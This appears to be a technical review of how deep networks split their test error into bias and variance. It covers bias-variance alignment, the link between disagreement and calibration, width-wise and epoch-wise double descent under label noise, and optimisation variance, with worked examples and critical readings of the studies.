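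On images that the networks classified correctly, squared bias and variance rose and fell together. A straight line relating the logarithm of one to the logarithm of the other fitted almost perfectly. R², the fraction of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.977:

| Dataset | Network | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
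| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

Chen and colleagues call this bias-variance alignment. With two classes, the two terms are equal when the probability given to the wrong class has a standard deviation between copies of about the same size as its average. If the right class is "cat" and the copies give it 0.99 on average, their predictions have a standard deviation of roughly 0.01.

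The fit is less exact than the R² values suggest. A logarithmic scale gives as much weight to images with an error of 0.00001 as to images with an error of 0.1, although only the latter matter much for the test error. On an ordinary scale the points form a widening cone, so that among harder images the variance can differ a good deal for the same bias. A slope of 0.9 also means that when squared bias grows tenfold, variance grows only about eightfold. (The caption to these figures names the logarithm of the bias, not of the squared bias, as the predictor. That would leave R² unchanged but halve the slopes, and the equation in the text uses the square.)

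On misclassified images, bias was larger than variance. With two classes, this must be so whenever the average prediction gives the right class a probability below one half, because the squared bias for each class is then above 0.25, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. With many classes, the same reasoning makes a larger bias more likely but does not quite guarantee it. Misclassified images also have the largest errors, so they contribute heavily to the test-set average. This partly explains why squared-loss measurements on good classifiers so often find that bias is larger than variance.

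Alignment appeared in two other image networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNet-V2, on ImageNet. It also appeared in the language model BERT when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies to sort questions into 47 types. Alignment hardly changed when they left out the bootstrap and varied only the seed. It disappeared when they decomposed the cross-entropy of the same ResNet-50s instead of the squared loss.

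Alignment also failed in small networks. Chen and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network at each of eight sizes on CIFAR-10. Bias and variance were not aligned in the smallest, a ResNet-8 with one filter in its first stage instead of the usual 16, but alignment became clearer as the networks grew. They conclude that it occurs only in overparameterised networks, but their own table makes that doubtful. A full-width ResNet-8 already had an R² of 0.979 with about 75,000 parameters, far below the 500,000 or so that the rule of thumb requires for CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, falls even further short of the billion required for ImageNet. Alignment seems to need a reasonably capable network, but not necessarily one that could fit every wrong label.

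### Does calibration explain the alignment?

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is calibration. They prove that the gap between squared bias and variance differs from the average of 1 − |f|² by at most twice the calibration error summed over the classes. Squared bias and variance should therefore be nearly equal in confident, well-calibrated networks.

This explains why the two terms are equal on average, but not why they are equal on each correctly classified image. In the ten-point example the average prediction is perfectly calibrated, yet the squared bias is 0.32 where the majority is right and 0.72 where it is wrong, while the variance is 0.48 throughout. The terms balance only when the two groups are pooled, whereas Chen and colleagues observed the alignment among correctly classified images alone. Their numerical check, on ResNet-8s at between a half and a sixteenth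 of normal width, does not help much either. The left side of the inequality lay between 0.63 and 0.76 and the limit between 0.70 and 0.90. The inequality held, but these networks were too poorly calibrated for it to imply that the two terms were close.

The other explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, a network's last layer maps all the training images of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes lie as far apart as possible. Chen and colleagues assume that a test image lands near the point for its class, displaced by a random amount that differs between copies of the network. They compute the bias and variance of the resulting probabilities.

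With two classes, the ratio of squared bias to variance in this model is always less than about three. Its lower limit is (2s − 1)²/e^(2s), where s measures how strongly the undisturbed point favours the right class, and this limit falls towards zero as s grows. At s = 5, the smallest value in their simulations, the exact formula gives a squared bias of less than half a percent of the variance. The model gives a plausible reason for the two terms to shrink together as images get easier, but not for them to be equal. Chen and colleagues also found that real networks often violate one of the model's assumptions, since the scores for right and wrong classes had noticeably different spreads.

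### Disagreement between two networks predicts their error

Calibration explains a related result that once looked odd. In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate training sets and counted how often the two chose different classes for a test image. This disagreement rate, which can be computed without labels, nearly equalled the test error. It could have been anything from zero, if both networks made the same mistakes, to twice the error, if they were never wrong on the same image. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the match is almost as close when both networks train on the same data and differ only in the random seed.

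They also proved that this equality between disagreement and error follows from calibration. Suppose there are two classes, and consider all the images for which a fraction q of the copies choose class A. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on these images with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of the images really are in class A, and a random copy is wrong on those with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are in class B, and a random copy is wrong on those with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q), as if the label were the vote of one more copy.

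Chen and colleagues connected this to bias and variance. If each network puts all its probability on one class, the disagreement between two copies equals the squared-loss variance, and the classification error equals half the total squared loss. Disagreement therefore equals error exactly when squared bias equals variance. In the ten-point example, the disagreement and error rates are both 0.48.

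This makes it possible to read variance shares off the results of Jiang and colleagues, by dividing the disagreement by twice the error. They trained 100 ResNet18s for each row below, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per network:

| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement | Implied variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 52% |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 | 52% |
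| Initial weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 | 46% |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 | 45% |

The variance shares are all close to one half, and they are lower in the last two rows, where the shared training data counts as bias. They apply when each network's output is reduced to a vote for a single class. The networks' actual probabilities are less extreme than these votes, which puts the variance share below one half for a calibrated ensemble.

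### When calibration fails

Jiang and colleagues did not explain why ensembles should be calibrated. In their experiments the calibration error was between 0.04 and 0.10, several times the actual gap between disagreement and error, so the theorem allows much larger gaps than they saw. They also tested ResNet50s on PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to error even across most changes of style, but not for three combinations, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

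Kirsch and Gal (2022) examined this weakness in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was much worse on CINIC-10. The premise therefore weakens where a warning would be most useful. Checking the premise also requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. The same objection applies to Chen and colleagues' proposal to estimate test error from variance alone.

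Kirsch and Gal found that the gap between error and disagreement levelled off as disagreement rose, even while calibration kept getting worse, so they did not show that the match between error and disagreement breaks down. Their calibration measures do not explain why the gap levelled off.

The direction of the failure affects the balance between the two terms more than its size does. If networks become overconfident on unfamiliar images, the identity for squared loss implies that bias must exceed variance by a wider margin. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested networks on data unlike their training set. Most of the drop in accuracy came from higher bias, while variance rose relatively little.

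## Which term is larger as ResNets and VGG networks grow?

Neal and colleagues found in 2018 that bias and variance can both fall as a network widens, but their networks were much simpler than a ResNet. Each had one hidden layer, with every unit connected to every pixel. They used none of the usual precautions against overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They also generally kept training long after the networks had fitted every training label. The networks still did not show high variance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which suggests that flexible networks do not necessarily have it.

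Their result for 100 MNIST digits depended more on the training step size. Bias and variance both fell as width grew when they tuned the step size separately for each width, but with one step size for all widths, the bias no longer fell steadily.

They also showed the effect on a task with a single input. They trained networks on 80 noisy points from a sine wave and plotted the curves that 100 trained copies had learned, at 12 widths from 5 to 10,000 units. The widest networks' curves resembled one another more closely than the narrow networks' curves did. They showed none of the wild swings from point to point, different for every training set, that textbooks use to illustrate high variance in flexible models.

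### Bias and variance in ResNet34

Yang and colleagues studied the same question in deep convolutional networks in 2020. In their main experiment, they trained each ResNet34 with squared loss on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. At width w, the four stages of layers in a ResNet34 have w, 2w, 4w and 8w filters. They varied w from 2 to 64, and give 16 as the regular width for CIFAR-10.

A ResNet34's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, from about 21,000 at width 2 to 1.3 million at width 16 and 21 million at width 64. As a rule of thumb, a network needs 250,000 parameters to fit 25,000 images in ten classes. A ResNet34 passes that number between widths 6 and 7, so it is overparameterised over most of the range of widths.

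Yang and colleagues describe the variance as small relative to the bias, though they do not give a ratio. As the networks widened, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a single peak and then fell. Total error fell throughout, which implies that bias fell faster than variance rose before the peak.

This result is compatible with the 2018 result of Neal and colleagues. Yang and colleagues point out that variance also rises before it falls in several of the 2018 plots. Neal and colleagues were arguing against the claim that variance must keep rising, and did not comment on this pattern.

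### How two curves give three shapes of error

The expected error is the sum of a falling bias and a variance that rises and falls. Yang and colleagues observe that this sum can take three shapes, depending on the scale of the variance. The invented numbers below use the same bias throughout and multiply the same variance curve by different amounts:

| Width | Bias | Small variance | Total | Medium variance | Total | Large variance | Total |
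|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

With the small variance, the total falls at every step, as it did for the ResNet34s. With the medium variance, it falls, rises and falls again, which is double descent. With the large variance, it rises and then falls.

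The total error rises with width when variance increases by more than bias decreases, whichever term is larger. Yang and colleagues explain the curve shapes by which term dominates. In their account, bias dominates throughout when the curve falls steadily, variance dominates throughout when it rises and then falls, and each dominates at different widths in double descent. This is slightly too simple, because in the medium case bias is larger at every width and the variance share peaks at 43%, yet the total still shows double descent. Similarly, adding 0.8 to every bias in the large-variance case would make bias larger at every width, but the total would still rise and fall.

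The shape also depends on where the measurements start. Without width 2, the double descent in the medium case becomes a simple rise and fall.

### Other networks, datasets and losses

Yang and colleagues then changed one or two features of the experiment at a time:

| Network | Dataset | Loss | Images per network | Networks per width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 (main run) | CIFAR-10 | Squared | 25,000 | 6 |
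| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 | Squared | 25,000 | 6 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | Squared | 10,000 | 5 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | Squared | 10,000 | 5 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 10,000 | 20 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy in training, squared in the decomposition | 10,000 | 5 |
| One hidden layer | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Squared | 10,000 | 5 |
| ResNet34 with 10% or 20% label noise | CIFAR-10 | Squared | 10,000 | 5 |

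The paper reports that in all of these runs bias falls as the network grows, while variance rises and then falls, so the shapes of the two curves are its best-supported results. The evidence on the sizes of bias and variance is weaker, because most of the variations rely on a single split of the data into five parts.

ResNeXt29 is a variant of ResNet that divides each layer's filters into parallel groups. Yang and colleagues widened it first by increasing the groups from two to four, and then by increasing the filters in each group from 1 to 32. The variance was again too small to produce double descent. The same was true of the networks with one hidden layer, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing instead of digits.

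The CIFAR-100 run is a harder test, because each network was trained on only about 100 images of each class. A network also needs more parameters to be overparameterised on CIFAR-100, since fitting 10,000 images takes about 100,000 parameters with ten classes and a million with 100. A ResNet34 reaches 100,000 parameters between widths 4 and 5 and a million at about width 14, so between those sizes it is overparameterised on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. The variance had a single peak on both datasets.

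Cross-entropy was the exception, since the total loss of the ResNet34s rose with width before it fell. Yang and colleagues classify this as the case where variance dominates, but for the reason given above, the shape of the curve alone cannot show that variance was the larger term.

This curve may also differ from double descent only because the experiment covered too narrow a range of widths. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and no variance. A ResNet34 with too few filters to learn anything would behave much like this. If the narrowest network in the experiment already had a loss below 2.30, the loss must have fallen at smaller widths than those measured, and including those widths would show a fall, a rise and a second fall.

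### Label noise and double descent

With clean labels and squared loss, Yang and colleagues typically saw test error fall steadily as the networks grew. They had to add label noise to produce double descent. They replaced 10% or 20% of the training labels with classes chosen at random and trained ResNet34s on 10,000 images each. The noise increased the variance enough that its rise outweighed the fall in bias.

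A simple calculation shows why label noise acts mainly on the variance. Suppose a network would classify every image correctly if its training labels were clean, and that it does so by copying the label of a similar training image. Replace a fraction p of the labels with classes drawn uniformly from ten. One replacement in ten happens to be right, so a copied label is wrong with probability 0.9p. The average of many copies of the network, each trained on separately corrupted data, then gives the right class 1 − 0.9p and each wrong class p/10. Summed over the ten classes,

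squared bias = (0.9p)² + 9(p/10)² = 0.9p²

variance = 1 − (1 − 0.9p)² − 9(p/10)² = 1.8p − 0.9p²

At 10% label noise the squared bias is 0.009 and the variance is 0.171. At 20% they are 0.036 and 0.324. Random labels differ between training sets, so their effects largely cancel in the average prediction but remain in the predictions of each trained copy of the network.

Real networks do not copy labels as literally as the calculation assumes. Wide networks evidently copy them less than networks near the peak do, since otherwise their variance would stay high. The calculation also assumes that each network is trained on a different set of wrong labels. This is true of the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who trained their networks on separate images.

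Yang and colleagues argue that double descent occurs because variance is unimodal, rising and then falling as networks widen. They think it is hard to find with clean labels because the rise in variance is usually too small to outweigh the fall in bias. They don't establish why variance falls in wide networks, but conjecture that regularisation, such as weight decay, is responsible.

### Can the ResNet and VGG results be compared?

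VGG11 is the only VGG network in these experiments, with five copies at each width. Its bias and variance curves have the same shapes as those of the ResNets, but their levels aren't directly comparable with those from the main ResNet34 run. The VGG11 networks trained on 10,000 images and the ResNet34s on 25,000, and this difference alone could make VGG11's bias and variance higher.

VGG11 is most fairly compared with the ResNet34s trained on 10,000 images, because those runs used the same loss, weight decay and number of epochs. At equal width, however, VGG11 has fewer than half as many parameters as ResNet34. It reaches the 100,000 parameters that the rule of thumb requires between widths 6 and 7, while ResNet34 reaches them between widths 4 and 5. If the variance peaks near that point, the two peaks should appear at different widths even if the networks otherwise behave identically. Any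 remaining gap could come from the number of layers, which is 11 in VGG11 and 34 in ResNet34, or from ResNet's shortcuts.

The falling bias and the hump in the variance do not require ResNet's shortcuts, since VGG11 has none and shows both.

### Deeper networks

Adding layers has a different effect from adding filters. When Yang and colleagues compared ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50 in the same setup as their main experiment, the deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance. Variance differed by only about 0.01, which is small compared with the changes in bias, so the total error usually fell with depth.

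An ordinary ResNet50 is built from three-layer "bottleneck" blocks, so Yang and colleagues rebuilt it from the simpler blocks of ResNet18 and ResNet34 to make depth the only difference. At large widths, the rebuilt ResNet50 had slightly higher bias than the two shallower networks, against the trend. They attributed this to difficulties in training it. In networks of 26, 38 and 50 layers built entirely from bottleneck blocks, bias again fell with depth and variance rose.

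Neal and colleagues had found something similar in networks without convolutions, but only with a particular choice of initial parameters. In plain networks, variance grew roughly in proportion to depth, but bias did not fall steadily, and networks with more than 20 layers took very long to train. Adding shortcuts let them train deeper networks, but bias, variance and test error all fell at first and then rose. When they chose the initial parameters so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers, bias fell with depth and variance slowly rose. Test error increased by about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers.

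Deepening a network therefore does seem to produce a mild form of the trade-off that Geman and colleagues expected from widening one. Yang and colleagues conclude that deeper networks are generally better as long as bias is the larger term, but add that beyond some depth the rising variance may outweigh the falling bias. The 0.1% increase that Neal and colleagues measured suggests that such a depth exists for their networks, and that going past it does little harm.

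### Corrupted images

Yang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images mainly raise the bias. They tested the ResNet34s from their main experiment, without retraining them, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects. The bias remained larger than the variance overall.

Networks trained on different halves of the clean data tend to fail on a blurred photograph in the same way. Greater depth helped somewhat, because the deeper ResNets had lower bias on the corrupted images too, though their variance was again higher.

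### Wide ResNets and DenseNets

Other groups have since found the hump in the variance. *Mitigating deep double descent by concatenating inputs* (Chen, Wang and Kyrillidis, 2021) repeated the ResNet34 measurement at widths from 1 to 64, on five sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the bias-variance decomposition for cross-entropy. The variance was again unimodal, with a sharp peak.

They then changed the data without adding new photographs. Each training example became a pair of joined images, with the label split equally between their classes. At test time, they paired every image with itself. The variance now rose later and more smoothly, and the bump in the test error moved with it.

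The peak moved only modestly in this experiment, which shows that the rule of thumb for overparameterised networks should not be read too literally. Ten thousand images make 100 million ordered pairs. If every pair counted as a separate example, fitting them would take about a billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the widest ResNet34 has, and none of the networks would have come near the peak. Presumably the peak moved no further because the pairs contain little information that the single images do not.

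Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, extended the measurements to two other designs. A Wide ResNet has more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet, and in a DenseNet each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. They trained 20 networks at each width with cross-entropy, on 10,000 images per network. Bias fell with width, and variance had a single peak in every case. They give the width of a network as the number of neurons in its last hidden layer, from which one can work out the approximate number of parameters at each peak:

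| Network | Dataset | Width at the peak | Parameters at the peak | Parameters by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-10 | 88 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | CIFAR-100 | 64 | 370,000 | 1,000,000 |

The variance seems to peak at about the size where a network becomes able to fit its whole training set, much as Belkin and colleagues' explanation of double descent would suggest. The agreement is good for CIFAR-10 but only rough for CIFAR-100. The tested widths are far apart, since each doubling multiplies the parameters of a Wide ResNet by about four, so the true peaks could lie some way to either side of the measured ones.

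Doimo and colleagues also investigated why variance falls beyond the peak. They took a wide trained network, kept a random subset of the neurons in its last hidden layer, removed the others and measured the error without retraining. In a Wide ResNet with 512 such neurons, trained on all of CIFAR-10, a random subset of about 100 could still classify almost all the training images correctly. They could also reconstruct the whole layer's activity nearly perfectly from such a subset, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated with one another. As the subsets grew, their error approached that of an ensemble of 20 networks, and the gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons.

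They conclude that a wide network contains several near-copies of the same set of features and averages over them. A single wide network would then work like a small ensemble, which may explain why its variance falls. The near-copies appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and fitted all their training images.

Doimo and colleagues also note that the near-copies start to appear at about twice the width at which variance peaks. That factor of two may be an artefact of training set size, because they measured the variance in networks trained on 10,000 images and studied the near-copies in networks trained on 50,000. By the rule of thumb, five times as many images require five times as many parameters, and so about 2.2 times the width. In networks trained on the same amount of data, the near-copies could start to appear at the width where variance peaks.

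On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet50s at up to four times the normal width, or nearly 400 million parameters. The widest network misclassified about 8% of the training images, so it was not overparameterised, and it contained no near-copies. It still had the best test accuracy of the five widths, 79.5% compared with 67.0% for the narrowest. Widening a network can therefore improve its test accuracy well before it can fit all the training data. But the explanation for falling variance on CIFAR-10 may not apply to larger datasets.

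None of this settles which term is larger under cross-entropy. The best evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who think bias is larger in Wide ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-10 because the gap between the two terms widened as each network was trained on more images. If they are right, bias is larger even under a loss that puts no upper bound on the variance.

### Vision transformers

A measurement on a vision transformer looks more like the textbook trade-off. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a transformer already trained on images and their captions. To get one network that could do two tasks, such as reading MNIST digits and recognising types of land in satellite photographs, they combined the parameters of two copies, each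 fine-tuned (trained further) on one of the tasks. They then adjusted the combined network using a small amount of additional data.

The researchers kept the network's width fixed and varied how many numbers the adjustment could alter, from a single coefficient for the strength of the combined changes to every parameter. For each amount of data, they drew 20 training sets and decomposed the cross-entropy.

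The more flexible methods had much higher variance and a higher total error when there were few examples. With more examples, their variance fell, and their lower bias gave them a lower total error than the less flexible methods. The results were similar for traffic signs as for digits, although the best degree of flexibility differed.

This does not contradict the findings on ResNets, because letting a method adjust more parameters is different from widening a network. Every adjustment starts from the same combined network. A method that can change only one coefficient has to stay close to that starting point, so its copies can hardly differ, whatever examples they are trained on. A ResNet trained from scratch, even a narrow one, is not held close to a good solution in this way.

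The shared starting point also affects the measured levels, since any variance that repeating the earlier training would have caused counts as bias.

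## Which term follows the test error during training on noisy labels?

Test error can also go through double descent as a network of fixed width trains, but researchers usually have to add wrong labels to the training set to see this epoch-wise version clearly. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues measured bias and variance after every epoch to find out which one causes it.

### Bias and variance over 250 epochs

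They trained one VGG and one ResNet on each of three datasets. In each case they shuffled 20% of the training labels, drew five random halves of the training set, and trained a network on each half for 250 epochs with cross-entropy and data augmentation. Their main experiment used Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate (the overall step size) of 0.0001.

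After each epoch, they took the majority vote of the five networks on every test image. The bias is the fraction of images on which the vote is wrong. They plot the variance as the fraction of the networks' answers that differ from the vote.

The bias fell quickly at first and then generally levelled off. The variance followed the test error almost exactly, including its small fluctuations. It started high, dropped, and then rose and fell again in a hump. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high start mainly to the zero-one loss. Networks that have barely begun to train give every class a similar probability, so tiny differences decide which class they predict. Variance and error would therefore be expected to fall together at the start, so the hump is the evidence that matters.

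The text of the paper does not list values for these curves, but the axes of the plots show roughly where they lie:

| Dataset | Networks | Axis marks for error, bias and variance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VGG11, ResNet18 | 0.05 to 0.30 for both |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13, ResNet18 | 0.10 to 0.40 for both |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16, ResNet34 | 0.4 to 0.9 for VGG16, 0.4 to 0.8 for ResNet34 |

These ranges depend far more on the dataset than on the choice between VGG and ResNet. On CIFAR-100 neither term can be much below 0.4, so the vote is wrong on more than three test images in ten throughout training, even when the bias is low compared with its starting value.

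### Does variance make up most of the error?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an undated draft that variance "contributes the most to the zero-one loss". This claim about the size of the variance does not appear in the abstract of the 2021 version. The curves support only the claim that variance changes with the test error during training.

One difficulty is that the plotted variance leaves out the sign, which hides the cases where disagreeing with a wrong vote lowers the error. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of images, and a fifth of the answers on those images differ from it. On the other 20% of images, three fifths of the answers differ from the vote, and a third of those are right. Then

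bias = 0.20

plotted variance = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28

net variance = 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.12

error = 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32

On a plot, the variance would lie above the bias, although bias accounts for most of the error. The two plotted values add up to 0.48, well above the error.

The close match between variance and error also follows partly from how the two are defined. Where the vote is right, the networks that disagree with it are exactly the ones that are wrong. So once the bias has levelled off and the vote is right on most images, the variance almost inevitably moves with the error. The more important finding is that the bias levels off, which was not guaranteed. If the wrong labels had misled most of the networks in the same way, the vote would have got worse as well, and the hump would have appeared in the bias.

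### Different amounts of label noise

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with label noise ranging from none to about 40%. More noise raised both the bias and the variance, but the variance was more sensitive to it and matched the test error better. At 10% noise, the variance had a clear valley between epochs 20 and 50, while the valley in the bias was less obvious. To their surprise, the amount of noise did not seem to affect when the test error reached its first minimum.

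A faint valley in the bias is expected because the random halves share some of their wrong labels. Each training image has a 50% chance of being in any one half, and therefore a 50% chance of being in at least three of the five halves. About half of the wrong labels therefore reach a majority of the networks and could affect the vote. The colour scales of these plots also run higher for bias (to about 0.5) than for variance (to about 0.4), so variance is not the larger term at every epoch and noise level.

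Because the experiment relies on label noise to make the effect conspicuous, it says little about ordinary training on clean labels.

### Why squared loss and cross-entropy hide the second descent

Zhang and colleagues chose zero-one loss because it shows double descent most clearly. When they scored ResNet18s with squared loss or cross-entropy instead, it was barely visible, and the test loss mostly kept rising after its first minimum.

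They attribute this to the output probabilities approaching 0 or 1 late in training. A misclassified image then adds more to the squared loss and cross-entropy, even if its predicted class has not changed. Multiplying the last layer's parameters by a number greater than 1 has the same effect, since it makes the network more confident without changing the predicted classes. The classification error can therefore fall while the squared loss and cross-entropy rise.

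### A measurement that points the other way

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, reached nearly the opposite result. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and measured the two terms by the method of Yang and colleagues. The test error went through double descent, but the variance kept rising throughout training, and it was the bias that fell, rose and fell again. (A sentence in their appendix swaps the two terms, but their introduction and the caption of the plot both have the variance rising.)

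The choice of loss could account for this, because the method they used splits squared loss or cross-entropy into bias and variance, not zero-one loss. For example, five networks might classify an image into one of two classes. At the peak of the test error, three are right, and each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.7. Later, four are right, and each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99.

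| | At the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one bias | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-one variance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Squared bias | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Squared-loss variance | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Both losses improve. The improvement comes entirely from lower variance under zero-one loss, but from lower bias under squared loss. Variance under squared loss roughly quadruples, because confident networks' predictions are further apart when they disagree. The two groups could therefore both be right, even about the same networks. But nobody has shown that this explains the conflict, and the experiments also differ in architecture and in how they divide the data.

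Heckel and Yilmaz attribute epoch-wise double descent to parts of the network that learn at different speeds. They worked this out for a linear model with many more training examples than features. Its expected error after t training steps is close to a constant plus one term for each feature:

U(t) = s²θ²(1 − ηs²)²ᵗ + (v/n)(1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ)²

Here s is the scale of the feature, θ its true coefficient, η the step size, v the variance of the label noise and n the number of training examples. The first part is squared bias, which falls during training, and the second is variance, which rises. Their sum falls and then rises, at a speed set by ηs². In one of the paper's examples, two features have scales of 1 and 0.15, so the model learns the first about 44 times as fast. Variance from the first feature raises the error, and then the falling bias from the second brings it down again.

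In this linear model the total bias can only fall and the total variance can only rise, so the model fits the rising variance that Heckel and Yilmaz measured in the convolutional network, but not the temporary rise in bias. Their better evidence is that double descent disappeared when they slowed down the last layer of the five-layer network and, in a separate test, the later half of a ResNet18. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, also derives double descent from training that runs at two speeds.

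### Ensembles remove the hump

The best later support for the variance explanation comes from Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*. They used CIFAR-10-N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong. The researchers trained eight ResNet18s on the same training set, varying only the random seed, and averaged their outputs. The single networks' error showed double descent, but the ensemble's did not.

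An ensemble's error is roughly the error without the variance, so the hump must have been mostly variance. This is a harder test than the one in 2021, because all eight networks learned from the same wrong labels and could easily have made the same mistakes. Instead, Ranjan and colleagues found that predictions on mislabelled training images were unstable, switching class from one epoch to the next about twice as often as predictions on correctly labelled images.

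Ensembles also turned double descent into a single descent for DenseNets that classified land use in satellite photographs. The exception was a task with Reddit data, where double descent appeared in the ensemble's prediction but not in the individual networks. That ensemble also averaged each network's parameters over the epochs, so its error is not a clean estimate of the bias.

The same experiments support the explanation of why cross-entropy behaves differently. At each epoch, Ranjan and colleagues rescaled the outputs to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data, and the outputs had to be scaled down more and more as training continued. With this correction, the loss and the classification error moved together.

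### When epoch-wise double descent appears

Researchers still disagree about the conditions for the effect. Heckel and Yilmaz argue that it does not require an overparameterised network, and their linear model shows it without one. But in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise showed it only if they were wide enough to fit the training set. The test error of the narrower networks did not fall again within 4,000 epochs. Both can be true, since an effect that is possible in a small linear model may still need a large network on CIFAR-10.

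Double descent during training depends on the kind of noise as well as the amount. In the simple model of *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), noise spread evenly over all directions in the data produces no double descent, but enough noise confined to the directions in which the data vary most does. With still more of this noise, the second descent no longer reaches a lower error than the first, so continuing to train brings no benefit.

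Label noise may not be the only cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. Their test loss showed double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were equally common. However, the unbalanced dataset was also almost nine times as large (7 million collisions compared with 800,000), so class balance was not the only difference.

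For standard image training, the most recent evidence still points to label noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise eliminated the double descent. With the noise present, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features was more accurate on clean labels than the network, so the features contained information that the last layer was not using well. The features deteriorated as test accuracy dropped, and the wrong labels dominated the changes to the last layer during the recovery. The paper does not separate bias from variance, so it cannot settle the dispute between the two earlier measurements.

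### Optimisation variance

Measuring variance requires several networks, and a labelled test set if the variance is to follow the test error. Zhang and colleagues proposed a substitute, optimisation variance, which needs only one network and its training data.

Take the network's parameters θ at the end of an epoch and a random batch B of training images. Let g(B) be the change that the optimiser would make to the parameters after seeing that batch. Apply the change, record the network's output scores f for an image x (the raw numbers that it normally converts into probabilities), undo the change, and repeat with other batches. The optimisation variance for that image is

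OV(x) = E|f(x; θ + g(B)) − E[f(x; θ + g(B))]|² / E|f(x; θ + g(B))|²

where E is the average over batches. The top measures how much the scores depend on the choice of batch, and dividing by their squared length makes epochs with large and small scores comparable. For example, if three batches lead to scores of (4.1, 0), (4.0, 0) and (3.9, 0) for two classes, the top is 0.0067, the bottom is 16.007, and the result is about 0.0004.

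Zhang and colleagues averaged optimisation variance over 1,000 training images and found that as few as ten batches gave a good estimate. The curves were roughly mirror images of test accuracy, although for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 the optimisation variance showed no clear double descent. The link is empirical. Optimisation variance measures how one network responds to a single training step, whereas the variance in the bias-variance decomposition measures how networks from separate training runs differ.

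They then used it to decide when to stop training. They smoothed the curve over ten epochs, stopped when it had not improved for ten more, and compared the result with stopping based on test accuracy. They tested all six pairs of network and dataset with two levels of label noise and four optimiser settings, leaving out one setting in which VGG11 trained unstably on SVHN. The two methods usually stopped at close to the same epoch. In one exception, theirs stopped near epoch 100 and the test accuracy method near epoch 40, but the test errors were always similar.

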